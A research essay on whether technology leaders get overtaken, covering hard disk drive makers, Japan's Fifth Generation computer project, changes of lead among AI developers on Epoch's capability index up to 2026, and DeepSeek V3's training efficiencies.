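Hard disk drives are the best-known case of leading companies failing to take up a new technology. When the business scholar Clayton Christensen began studying why good firms fail, a friend suggested he look at disk drives for the same reason geneticists study fruit flies, which is that the generations are so short. Of the 17 firms making the drives in 1976, all except IBM's operation had failed or been taken over by 1995. Another 129 firms entered the industry, and 109 of them also failed.

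For *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) collected the specifications of every disk drive model that any company introduced from 1975 to 1994. Established firms always led when a new technology improved drives in ways that existing customers wanted, however difficult the technology was. He had expected to find that the leaders couldn't keep up with the pace of change. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on a new kind of recording head. Of about 60 firms that entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, only four tried to use such heads in their first products, and all four failed commercially.

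What brought the leaders down was a series of smaller drives, which were fairly simple to make and at first seemed inferior. Christensen compares typical drives from 1981:

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Main customers | Minicomputer makers | Desktop computer makers |
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to reach data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
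| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |
| Price | $3,000 | $2,000 |

A company that built desk-sized minicomputers had no use for the smaller drive, but the drive was small and cheap enough to be worth having in the new desktop computers. Its capacity then grew by about 50 per cent a year, while the capacity that minicomputer buyers wanted grew by about 25 per cent. At those rates, a drive that started at 10 megabytes would take about eight years to satisfy a customer who had originally wanted 40.

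The same thing had happened with larger drives. Two-thirds of the companies making 14-inch drives never introduced an 8-inch one, and the rest were about two years behind the newcomers. Every 14-inch maker eventually left the industry. Half of the 8-inch makers never introduced a 5.25-inch drive, and by 1988 only 35 per cent of the firms established in 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers were offering a 3.5-inch one.

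The leaders knew about the new drives and could build them. When established firms introduced smaller drives, these performed as well as the newcomers'. Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, was showing customers working 3.5-inch prototypes in early 1985, less than a year after the first 3.5-inch drive appeared. Its customers wanted 40 or 60 megabytes for their next computers, but the prototypes held 20, so the manager in charge of the project lowered his sales estimates and Seagate's executives cancelled the project. By the time Seagate began selling 3.5-inch drives in 1988, the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth of them.

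Seagate had the new method but wasn't using it. Hard disk drives are therefore a poor precedent for the fear of an unknown challenger with a secret breakthrough, and a better one for a leader that examines a new method, asks its customers about it, and turns it down.

Leaders could move quickly when their own customers wanted the change. In 1989 a newcomer called Prairietek announced a 2.5-inch drive and captured nearly the whole $30 million market for that size. Conner Peripherals was already selling 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers, who needed smaller drives. It announced its own 2.5-inch drive in early 1990 and had 95 per cent of the market by the end of the year. Prairietek went bankrupt in 1991.

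An AI developer that followed its customers as closely as Seagate did might neglect a paradigm that could not yet write good software or answer questions reliably. But the leading developers say they are trying to build AGI, which gives them a reason to look beyond what today's customers ask for. The protection this offers depends on whether they think the new paradigm could lead to AGI.

### What the old sales were worth

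Christensen compares established firms with newcomers. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) examines whether a firm's position in the race affects how much it innovates, using the same industry. He found that firms trailing the technological leader innovated more, as Reinganum's model would suggest. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own computers and where there were many new entrants, perhaps because rivals' moves matter less in those situations.

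This is consistent with Christensen's finding that established firms led every improvement their customers wanted, because an established firm can also be a trailing one. It also doesn't mean that the trailing firms usually got ahead, since a follower may innovate more simply because it has more catching up to do.

Neither study separates the possible reasons for an incumbent's delay. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) does this for hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998 by estimating three influences. First, a firm that introduces a new drive loses some sales of its old one. This loss, called cannibalization, is the source of the replacement effect. Second, the firm may, however, want to move early to preempt its rivals. Third, innovation may cost an established firm more or less than it costs a newcomer. Igami concludes that cannibalization explains at least 57 per cent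 of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants.

An earlier draft, Igami (2013), describes the method in detail and gives a slightly lower headline figure of 51 per cent. It concentrates on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Igami first estimated how readily buyers would replace one size with the other, and how much each cost to make. He used these estimates to calculate what a firm could expect to earn with any given number of competitors. He then estimated the innovation costs that would best explain when firms had adopted the new drive, entered the industry or left it.

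He could then remove one influence at a time from the model and see how the gap changed. To remove cannibalization, he split each incumbent into two independent businesses, one selling old drives and the other free to develop new ones. The gap in the table is the difference between the share of entrants and the share of incumbents that had adopted the new drive, averaged over several years.

| Simulation in the 2013 draft | Gap in percentage points |
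|---|---|
| All three influences present | 10.3 |
| No cannibalization | 5.3 |
| No preemption | 16.5 |
| No cost advantage for incumbents | 51.7 |

Removing cannibalization roughly halves the gap. The other two results suggest that incumbents would have been even slower without the threat from rivals, and much slower without their cost advantage. Igami estimates that incumbents paid less than half as much to adopt the new drive as newcomers paid to enter with it. He cautions that the newcomers' figure includes the cost of getting into the industry, much of which they could recover by selling the business. Newcomers may therefore have been better at the innovation itself.

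The threat of competition pushed incumbents to adopt the new drive only for a while. In the model, an incumbent's chance of adopting it in a given year rises to 37 per cent in 1988, then drops to 1 per cent. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and joining them was no longer worth the cost.

Igami and Christensen disagree about why the incumbents waited. The firms in Igami's model correctly foresee how demand and production costs will develop, so they wait because waiting is more profitable, not because they make the mistake Christensen attributes to Seagate. Igami also treats the two drive sizes as competitors for the same desktop computers, while Christensen says the early 3.5-inch drives went mainly into portable machines and small desktops. If Christensen is right, an early launch would have displaced fewer of Seagate's existing sales than the model assumes, and cannibalization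 would explain less of the delay.

If Igami is right, the largest cause of delay in disk drives should have little effect on an AI developer that expects AGI to be worth far more than its present sales. But if Christensen is right, such a developer could still make Seagate's mistake of judging a new paradigm by how well it does the old one's job.

### Checking Christensen's other cases

In his first two books, Christensen extended his explanation from disk drives to many other industries. According to his theory of disruptive innovation, established firms keep improving their products until they are better than most customers need. A challenger then enters the market with a simpler product, and the established firms lose even though they could have responded.

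Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested this account in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They took all 77 examples from the two books and questioned roughly 80 experts on those industries. If the experts on a case disagreed about part of the theory, King and Baatartogtokh counted that part as confirmed.

Even so, King (2017) reports in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* that only seven of the 77 cases fitted the theory in full. The claim that products had become better than customers needed held up least often, in 17 cases according to Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015). In almost 40 per cent of the cases, the incumbents couldn't have responded to the challenger. Postal services, for instance, had no good answer to email. In almost 40 per cent of the cases, the challenger didn't displace the incumbents.

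A case must pass on all four parts of the theory to count, but some parts matter more than others to the fear of leapfrogging. The theory did worst on whether the leader's products had become better than customers need. That result does little to weaken the fear, because a challenger can overtake a leader either way. It matters more that incumbents lost substantial market share in just over 60 per cent of the cases. It is surprising that so many incumbents kept their position, since Christensen chose these cases as examples of disruption. Leaders in general probably lose substantial market share less often.

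Seagate could have built the new drive in time but chose not to. Other incumbents, such as the postal services, couldn't have saved themselves even by paying closer attention. An AI leader would be in the same position as the postal services if a new paradigm made its chips, data and skills useless all at once. This is possible, but most proposed paradigms seem to involve a less complete break.

King says that studies of the disk-drive industry itself have also contradicted the theory's basic predictions. One of the two he cites is his own earlier work with Christopher Tucci, *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches*. Christensen responded to such failed tests by saying that researchers had oversimplified the theory. Two contributors to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debating Disruptive Innovation* also disputed the conclusions about the 77 cases. King and Baatartogtokh didn't want to discard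 the theory. They thought its case studies could give "warnings of what may happen" but were no substitute for careful analysis.

King's essay also includes a warning about leaders that respond too eagerly. Kodak, which had dominated photographic film, consulted Christensen about digital photography and followed a plan he praised. For a time it sold more digital cameras than anyone else in North America, with 28 per cent of the market. It still went bankrupt, because digital cameras earned narrow margins and customers no longer had to keep buying film. Its rival Fujifilm put more effort into finding other uses for its skill with chemicals and thin films, and survived. Kodak had adopted the new technology in time, but its digital business was worth much less than its film business had been. A leading AI developer that switched to a better way of building AI would be less likely to have that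 problem if the new systems could do everything the old ones did and more.

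## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the American response

In the early 1980s, the United States spent heavily to answer Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, whose method was still unproven. This was nearly the opposite of Seagate's decision to turn down a new kind of disk drive that it could have built.

Japan announced the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in October 1981, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched it in 1982 as a ten-year programme. *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982) described it as a national effort to develop highly innovative computers for the 1990s. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the research took place at Japanese computer companies and at a special centre called ICOT. The government spent more than 50 billion yen on the project, or about $400 million at 1992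 exchange rates.

At the time, the United States led every other country in virtually every important aspect of computer research and development, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the main American response. But Japan had already challenged American carmakers and electronics firms, and was doing the same in memory chips. MITI had helped Japan's chip makers and now hoped to repeat their success with whole computers. It also wanted to show that Japan could do more than copy American technology, according to *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009), a paper critical of the project's approach.

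### The bet on logic

Most computers of the time had a single processor, which fetched a piece of data from memory, worked on it, returned the result and then fetched the next piece. Programmers had to spell out the steps in order. The Japanese planned to replace both the single processor and this step-by-step programming.

In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Suppose the facts are that Anna is Ben's parent and Ben is Carla's parent, and the rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If a user asks who Carla's grandparents are, the computer will find Anna. It can also use the same facts and rule to find Anna's grandchildren, although nobody has written instructions for either search. Prolog, first developed in France in the 1970s, is the best-known logic programming language.

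The Fifth Generation computers would have large stores of facts and rules, called knowledge bases, and many processors reasoning about them at once. If a question could be answered in several ways, different processors could try them simultaneously. Engineers measured the speed of such machines in logical inferences per second, where an inference is roughly one application of a rule. The logic machines of the early 1980s performed about 10,000 per second. Japan was aiming for between 100 million and 1 billion, which would be 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast.

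If the plan worked, many of American companies' advantages would matter less. IBM and its American rivals knew how to build conventional computers, and their customers owned much software written for those machines. Logic programming had developed mainly outside the United States, so MITI hoped to leapfrog the Americans by building on it, according to *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems*. This resembles the fresh start in the trade model of Brezis and colleagues.

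The Japanese were also taking up data-flow computing, an American idea that the Americans had neglected. In a data-flow computer, each operation starts as soon as its inputs are ready, instead of waiting its turn in a fixed sequence. Roland and Shiman report that researchers had greatly improved such designs in the late 1970s, but nobody in the United States had tried them in practice.

### How the alarm spread

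Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was among the first Americans to warn about Japan's plan. He feared that Japan would take American advances in chips, computer design and AI to market first. When he learned of the plan, he wrote to the heads of computer companies and lobbied defence officials.

After visiting Japan, the Stanford AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum published *The Fifth Generation* (1983) with the writer Pamela McCorduck. The book warned that Japan was about to dominate AI, as it had other technologies invented in the United States. Feigenbaum gave a similar warning to a congressional committee. According to Roland and Shiman, many computer scientists ridiculed him as "chicken little", but Congress took him seriously. He also had an interest in the outcome, because one of the bodies he said could respond was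 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds advanced research for the American military and had long funded his work.

The table compares the Japanese project with three programmes that followed it.

| Programme | Dates | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1992 | More than ¥50 billion from the government |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), United States | Opened in 1983 | About $300 million in its first eight years |
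| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion from the government |
| Alvey, Britain | 1984–1990 | About £350 million from government and industry |

MCC was a research company owned by competing American firms. William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, called a meeting of 18 industry leaders in early 1982, partly in response to Dertouzos's warnings. MCC opened in September 1983 with 19 member companies. Each paid a fee to join and then chose which research to support. For three years, only the companies that had paid for a line of research could use the patents from it. Congress helped in 1984 by reducing the damages that firms in such ventures might have to pay under competition law.

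Britain sent a delegation to Japan in October 1981 to discuss collaborating, but ended up setting up its own programme, Alvey. The programme brought companies and universities together to research computing, including ways to store and use expert knowledge.

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme was the largest of the responses. Its 1983 plan, *Strategic Computing*, asked for $50 million in the first year, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third, and an estimated $600 million over five years. The programme was to produce a vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. These would depend on faster chips, parallel computers and AI software, which DARPA meant to develop at the same time.

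### Why Japan didn't overtake

The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without giving Japan the lead in computing, partly because ordinary processors kept getting faster. Suppose engineers start building a special machine ten times as fast as today's ordinary computers, while ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months. If the machine takes three years to build, ordinary computers will be four times as fast by then, and the machine will be only 2.5 times as fast as they are. If it takes five years, it will have no speed advantage.

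Makers of ordinary processors could also spread the cost of each improvement over far more customers. Roland and Shiman write that most computer professionals, including those around DARPA, looked down on the personal computer. Yet competition in that market eventually drove research spending far above the billion dollars spent on Strategic Computing. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's most important line of computers, came closer to predicting this. In a 1984 report to the Pentagon, he recommended more powerful microcomputers, which he thought market forces were already improving.

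The other reason was that reasoning proved hard to divide among many processors. If a tenth of a task must be done in sequence and any number of processors can share the rest, 64 processors finish the task about 8.8 times as fast as one. A thousand processors finish it only 9.9 times as fast, and adding more can never make it more than 10 times as fast.

Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, described a related difficulty in a 1983 draft of the American plan. Programmers can often divide a large numerical calculation into parts before it starts, but in a chain of reasoning each result may determine what the computer has to do next, so the computer must divide the work as it goes. In their history of Strategic Computing, Roland and Shiman conclude that most problems in the symbolic logic of AI had to be solved step by step and did not fit easily onto parallel machines.

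The Japanese made their task easier by switching from Prolog to a different kind of logic language. When Prolog reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another rule. This is convenient for the programmer, but the untried possibilities are hard to track when hundreds of processors are working at once. In the new kind of language, each rule begins with a test, and the computer commits to the first rule whose test succeeds. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* describes how the project made the switch after the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro visited ICOT.

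Suppose Carla has a second parent, Dan, and there is a separate rule for finding grandparents through each parent. Prolog would search Ben's side and could then go back and search Dan's. A committed-choice language would use whichever rule passed its test first and discard the other, unless the programmer had written the second search explicitly. Committed-choice languages were better suited to parallel machines, but they lacked some of the automatic searching that had made logic programming attractive.

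The machines also failed to find a market. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), another critical account, says that MITI's strategy backfired because Japanese companies refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products. The companies had little reason to do so if customers could buy ordinary computers that improved every year and ran their existing software.

The project did better as research. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits it with a series of parallel machines, new programming languages, and advances in parallel databases and automated theorem proving. It also trained a generation of Japanese researchers in fields where the country had been weak. These were respectable results for a research programme, and the project is remembered as a failure partly because people had claimed it would achieve much more.

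Strategic Computing had much the same trouble with software. Its AI programs worked for particular jobs, but engineers had to design each one separately, and DARPA never achieved the general-purpose reasoning it had promised. The programme did help make large parallel computers practical. It also produced a planning tool that the army used in 1990 to move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

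### Did fear of Japan bring in the money?

Garvey (2020), in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race*, writes that Japan's announcement started a worldwide AI arms race that lasted more than a decade. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, writes that the United States followed Japan's example with Strategic Computing. The order of events fits this account, but Kahn was already trying to raise spending on computer research before Japan's announcement.

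Kahn took over DARPA's computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. DARPA had cut back on basic research in the mid-1970s, and Kahn thought that chips, parallel computers and AI were ready for rapid progress. By 1982, the office's budget had recovered to $82 million. The Reagan administration was also expanding the military budget and looking for advanced technology that the Soviet Union couldn't match.

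Successive drafts of the American plan show how easily one threat could replace another. In September 1982, Kahn proposed a six-year programme costing $648 million to $730 million and justified it by competition with Japan. By May 1983, the Soviet Union had taken Japan's place in the argument, although most of the proposed research was the same. The summary of the final plan, published that October, justifies the programme by military needs and doesn't mention Japan.

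Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted a programme that the armed services would support, which helps to explain the change. But he kept using Japan to win over Congress, although he and Kahn had visited the country and concluded that the Japanese were far behind in computing and AI and were taking the wrong approach. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, adding that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. He also said he had gone to Japan to collect material for it.

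Cooper said this in hindsight and may have made himself sound shrewder than he had been. But the alarm in Congress was real. In April 1983, Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million for the programme's first year, and Battista thought he should spend substantially more. Roland and Shiman conclude that, of the three arguments for the programme, the Japanese threat did the most to persuade Congress, even though Kahn and Cooper believed in it least.

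So the fear probably explains why Congress paid for the programme better than it explains why DARPA wanted it. The programme's first-year funding of $50 million equalled about 60 per cent of the 1982 budget of Kahn's office. Military spending was growing, so Congress might have provided some of that money anyway, but nobody can say how much.

MCC is better evidence of sincere fear, because its members were spending their own money. But much of their fear came from Japan's success in memory chips and had little to do with logic programming. Japanese firms were taking the memory chip market by manufacturing well, which is ordinary competition along the same technological path. The Pentagon had started a programme to improve military chips in 1979, two years before the Fifth Generation announcement, and was prepared to spend $320.5 million on it. Japan's success with chips made it easier to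 believe that it would also succeed with a new kind of computer, even though the two required different skills.

### A challenger in plain sight

Two of the four conditions for a warranted fear of leapfrogging were clearly not met in this case. Japan's method was not better, and the United States had ample warning. The project would have been hard to keep secret because it needed public money and the help of several companies. Japan also announced its goals at the outset and welcomed foreign researchers.

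The Americans could probably have copied the method in time, too. Kahn's May 1983 draft included logic machines meant to reach 100 million inferences per second by 1990, the lower end of Japan's target. President Reagan signed the law funding Strategic Computing in December 1983, 26 months after Japan's announcement, when most of the Japanese project was still to come. The remaining condition, that the leader did not already have the new method, was only partly met, because American researchers knew the main ideas even though American companies were not building their computers around them.

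People who knew what the Japanese were doing still disagreed about whether it would work. Feigenbaum returned from Japan alarmed, while Kahn and Cooper returned reassured. All three knew a great deal about computing, and members of Congress had no reliable way to tell who was right.

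## How often the lead in AI has changed hands

Japan's new kind of computer never put the country ahead of the United States. The clearest case of overtaking in modern AI was by OpenAI, which used a method that Google had invented.

### The transformer, from 2017 to 2022

In June 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, a new design for networks that process language. Earlier networks read a passage one word at a time and had to finish each word before starting the next. A transformer compares every word with every other and learns which ones are relevant to each other. A 1,000-word passage requires about a million comparisons at each stage, but chips can make them in parallel. Researchers could therefore train much larger networks in the same time.

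The first transformer was built for translation, with one half reading the original sentence and the other writing the translation. OpenAI kept the writing half and trained it to predict the next word of ordinary text, which produced the first GPT model in June 2018. Google's best-known model of that year, BERT, used the reading half. Google trained it to fill in hidden words, which made it good at working out what a search query meant. By late 2019, Google was using BERT in its search engine.

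OpenAI then made its models bigger, going from 117 million adjustable settings in the first GPT to 175 billion in GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, which could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples. It later used people's ratings of answers to train its models to follow instructions, and it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

By early 2022, OpenAI had the leading publicly available language models, but Google may have had one as good in the laboratory. That April, Google described PaLM, a transformer with 540 billion parameters, and reported that it beat GPT-3 and other large models on 28 of 29 language tasks. Google could still build such systems but hadn't turned them into a product that people could talk to.

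Caution is the best documented reason Google didn't release a chatbot before ChatGPT. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, and his colleague Daniel De Freitas had worked on a chatbot at Google and wanted to release it to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives refused because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company. CNBC reported that soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's.

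The evidence that concern for search revenue held Google back is weaker. Analysts and former employees have mostly inferred it from the size of the business. Google's position was an almost pure case of the replacement effect, because search brought in about $149 billion in 2021, more than half of its parent company's revenue, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves fewer advertisements to click on.

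Google's researchers were also split between two labs. Google Brain built PaLM, while DeepMind, which Google had owned since 2014, built its own large language models. This duplication is documented, but any estimate of how much it delayed Google would be a guess.

Google resembles Seagate, which had working prototypes of the new disk drive but put off selling it. Google quickly used the transformer to improve search, but was slower to adopt it for uses that might have competed with search. It also had plenty of warning, since OpenAI published a long paper on GPT-3 more than two years before releasing ChatGPT.

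### Seventeen changes at the top

The lead can be tracked more closely from 2023 onward. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranks models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of tests into a single scale. Epoch estimates how hard each test is by using models that have taken several of the same tests, and a model gets a higher score for doing well on harder tests. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, the calculation does not use release dates or computing power, so a model gets no credit for being new.

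OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of lead up to June 2026. The median leading model held the lead for about seven weeks.

That figure overstates how often the lead passed between companies, because in eight of the 17 changes OpenAI replaced its own best model. The table uses Epoch AI's release dates and lead times to show how long each company held the lead.

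| Company | Model that took the lead | Date | Days until another company led |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 216 |
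| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 180 |

Between February 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI led about 80 per cent of the time. Its rivals passed it four times in that period, and each time it regained the lead within three months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then took the lead from OpenAI in June 2026.

Some of the changes may not have happened. Epoch counts any increase in the score, however small, as a change of lead. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the margin of error on each score was several points. The change of June 2026 is just as doubtful. ProPakistani reported at the time that Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. One edition of Epoch's data has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and the edition of September 2026 has Claude Fable 5 ahead by 0.8. Epoch has since adopted a statistical method that gives better-justified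 estimates of uncertainty (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

Which developer leads also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI returned to the top with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. But Lee reports separate scores for mathematics and software engineering in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

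The contest was still close in late 2026. By the time Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) was published, the two models in its title had the highest scores on Epoch's index. On a separate index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57 on 27 October. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon a day later with a score of 59, and that Claude Fable 5.2 then passed it with 65.

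Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led Epoch's index since GPT-4, and all their leading models have been large language models. Most changes in the lead came from training a better model of the same general kind, or from releasing it a few weeks earlier than a rival. When companies are this close, the order at the top depends partly on release dates. With one partial exception, followers took the lead by catching up and edging ahead.

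### o1 and the months it took to copy

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, the first of what the industry calls reasoning models. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps, which may run to thousands of words, before they answer, whereas an ordinary language model begins its answer at once.

People had already been asking models to show their working. The new part was training a model to do this well and at length. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem and gets the right answer in two. Training adjusts its settings so that the kinds of steps in those two attempts become more likely. After many problems, the model more often checks its results, identifies mistakes and abandons an approach that isn't working. No person has to write out the correct reasoning, because a computer can check the final answer. The trained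 model also tends to do better when it has more time for a problem.

OpenAI reported that its existing model, GPT-4o, solved 12 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, and that the full version of o1 solved 74 per cent. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best score rose from about 129 to 136.6 in a day, which was well over a year's progress at the previous rate of about 6 points a year. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived.

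This was a small leapfrog by the definition used here. Anthropic led by about one point, and OpenAI passed it with a different way of training. o1 was hardly a new paradigm, though, because it was still a large language model and ran on the same kinds of chips. Its release wasn't a complete surprise either, since Reuters had reported on the project, code-named Strawberry, two months earlier.

OpenAI didn't publish the details of its method and hid most of the model's working from users. Even so, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that scored higher than both o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI had already released the full o1 in December 2024, and Google passed that after 98 days. So rivals took three to four months to match each release, but OpenAI stayed in front for six and a half months.

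Anthropic, the company that OpenAI had passed, took longer. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat o1-mini's score in February 2025, after about five and a half months. OpenAI had advanced further by then, so copying its method didn't put Anthropic back in first place. Anthropic didn't lead the index again until June 2026, 21 months after losing the lead.

A company could be second for 21 months and still be close to the leader. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost exactly what GPT-5 had scored in August, which puts Anthropic about three and a half months behind OpenAI. A company that close can still compete for customers and researchers, and it can take the lead whenever a rival falters. The index can't settle whether three months behind would be close enough at the moment somebody built AGI.

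### Google's return

Google's recovery from ChatGPT was slower than the response to o1. In April 2023 it merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, which suggests its executives thought keeping them separate was a disadvantage. Gemini 1.0 Pro, released that December, scored 117 on Epoch's index, about 9 points below GPT-4. In May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 appeared, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-4. In August 2024, Google brought back Shazeer in a deal with his company that reportedly cost $2.7 billion.

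Google took first place in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 28 months after the release of ChatGPT. It lost the lead after three weeks, regained it in November with Gemini 3 Pro and lost it again three weeks later. Google was able to recover after being overtaken, but it had unusual means of doing so. It designed its own AI chips, employed many of the world's leading researchers and could pay for its AI work out of advertising. Its search revenue also kept growing, from about $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024. A leader that depended on selling access to the best model would have had a harder time recovering.

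Google took well over a year to match GPT-4, so its *c* in the copying condition was large. It survived because *m*, the month when being overtaken starts to do lasting harm, had not yet arrived.

### How far behind the overtakers were

No company has held a two-year lead since Epoch's scores begin. The longest lead on the index is GPT-4's, at just under a year. OpenAI released nothing that scored higher than GPT-4 for almost a year, and Anthropic reached the same level with a language model of the usual kind rather than a new method.

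The largest gap that any company has closed in a single release is about 6.5 points, between Google's best earlier model and o1. At 14 points a year, that is less than six months of progress. Anthropic was about 5 points behind before it released Claude 3 Opus, or ten months of progress at the slower pace of the time. The frequent changes at the top are good evidence that a lead of a few months is insecure, but poor evidence about how secure a lead of several years would be, because no developer has had one.

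The figures for o1 allow a rough test. Suppose a leader is 12 points ahead, which was two years of progress before reasoning models. A follower discovers something as powerful as o1 and gains 7.6 points at once, which leaves it 4.4 points behind. It then advances at 14 points a year. If the leader continues with the old method at 6 points a year, the gap shrinks by 8 points a year and the follower catches up in between six and seven months. If the leader has stopped altogether, the follower catches up in just under four months.

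DeepSeek took a little over four months to match the first reasoning models. A leader that copied a rival's advance at that speed would keep its lead if it had kept advancing at the old pace in the meantime, and would lose it by a couple of weeks if it had stopped. Either way, it would soon be using the better method with its greater resources. On this evidence, an advance the size of o1 would seriously threaten a leader two years ahead only if being second for a short time would do that leader serious harm.

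The test assumes that the leader learns of the new method on the first day, as everyone did when OpenAI put o1 on sale. Epoch's index covers only released models. OpenAI had results from the full version of o1 three months before releasing it. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic was using an internal model in late 2026 from a later generation than the one it had just released, though the two were fairly close in ability. A challenger that didn't need customers might keep its method private for much longer.

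It also assumes that the method is easy to copy. Reasoning models started from language models that every large developer already had. None of the lead changes on Epoch's index involved a new paradigm, so the index can't be used to estimate how long a leader would need to copy one.

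## DeepSeek and the question of who gains from cheaper training

DeepSeek took a little over four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning models. Investors were alarmed in January 2025 by how little money it seemed to have needed. If a small company could build a model of that quality for a few million dollars, huge data centres might not protect a leader from a challenger with a cheaper method.

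DeepSeek is a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal was always AGI and that it wasn't interested in developing products. DeepSeek released a general language model, DeepSeek-V3, on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the models on their own computers.

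### How V3 saved computing

The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a language model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them on any one token (a word or piece of a word). V3 can do this because it is a mixture of experts, meaning that most of its parameters belong to small sub-networks called experts. At each stage, the model scores 256 experts for the current token and uses the best eight, along with one expert that works on every token. The experts develop their specialities during training, without anyone assigning them.

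A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for every parameter in use. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as much computing. The real saving is much smaller, because a conventional model of that size would also have performed better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates from earlier studies that a mixture of experts roughly halves the computing needed for a given result.

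The design is inefficient when too many tokens go to the same few experts, because the chips that hold those experts fall behind while others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a heavy penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on slightly lowering the scores of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones.

V3 also saves memory by compressing the record that a transformer keeps of every token it has processed. A transformer needs this record because it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that the compression shrinks the record by up to 93.3 per cent. This mainly makes the model cheaper to use, not to train, but the benefit is large for a reasoning model that writes thousands of words before it answers.

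DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the more usual 16-bit ones. Shorter numbers take less memory and chips can multiply them faster, but they are less exact, and rounding errors can add up over a long training run. DeepSeek therefore kept higher precision for some calculations. It says it was the first to show that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model.

DeepSeek used Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules. It wrote software that let the chips keep calculating while data moved between them, which hid most of the delay.

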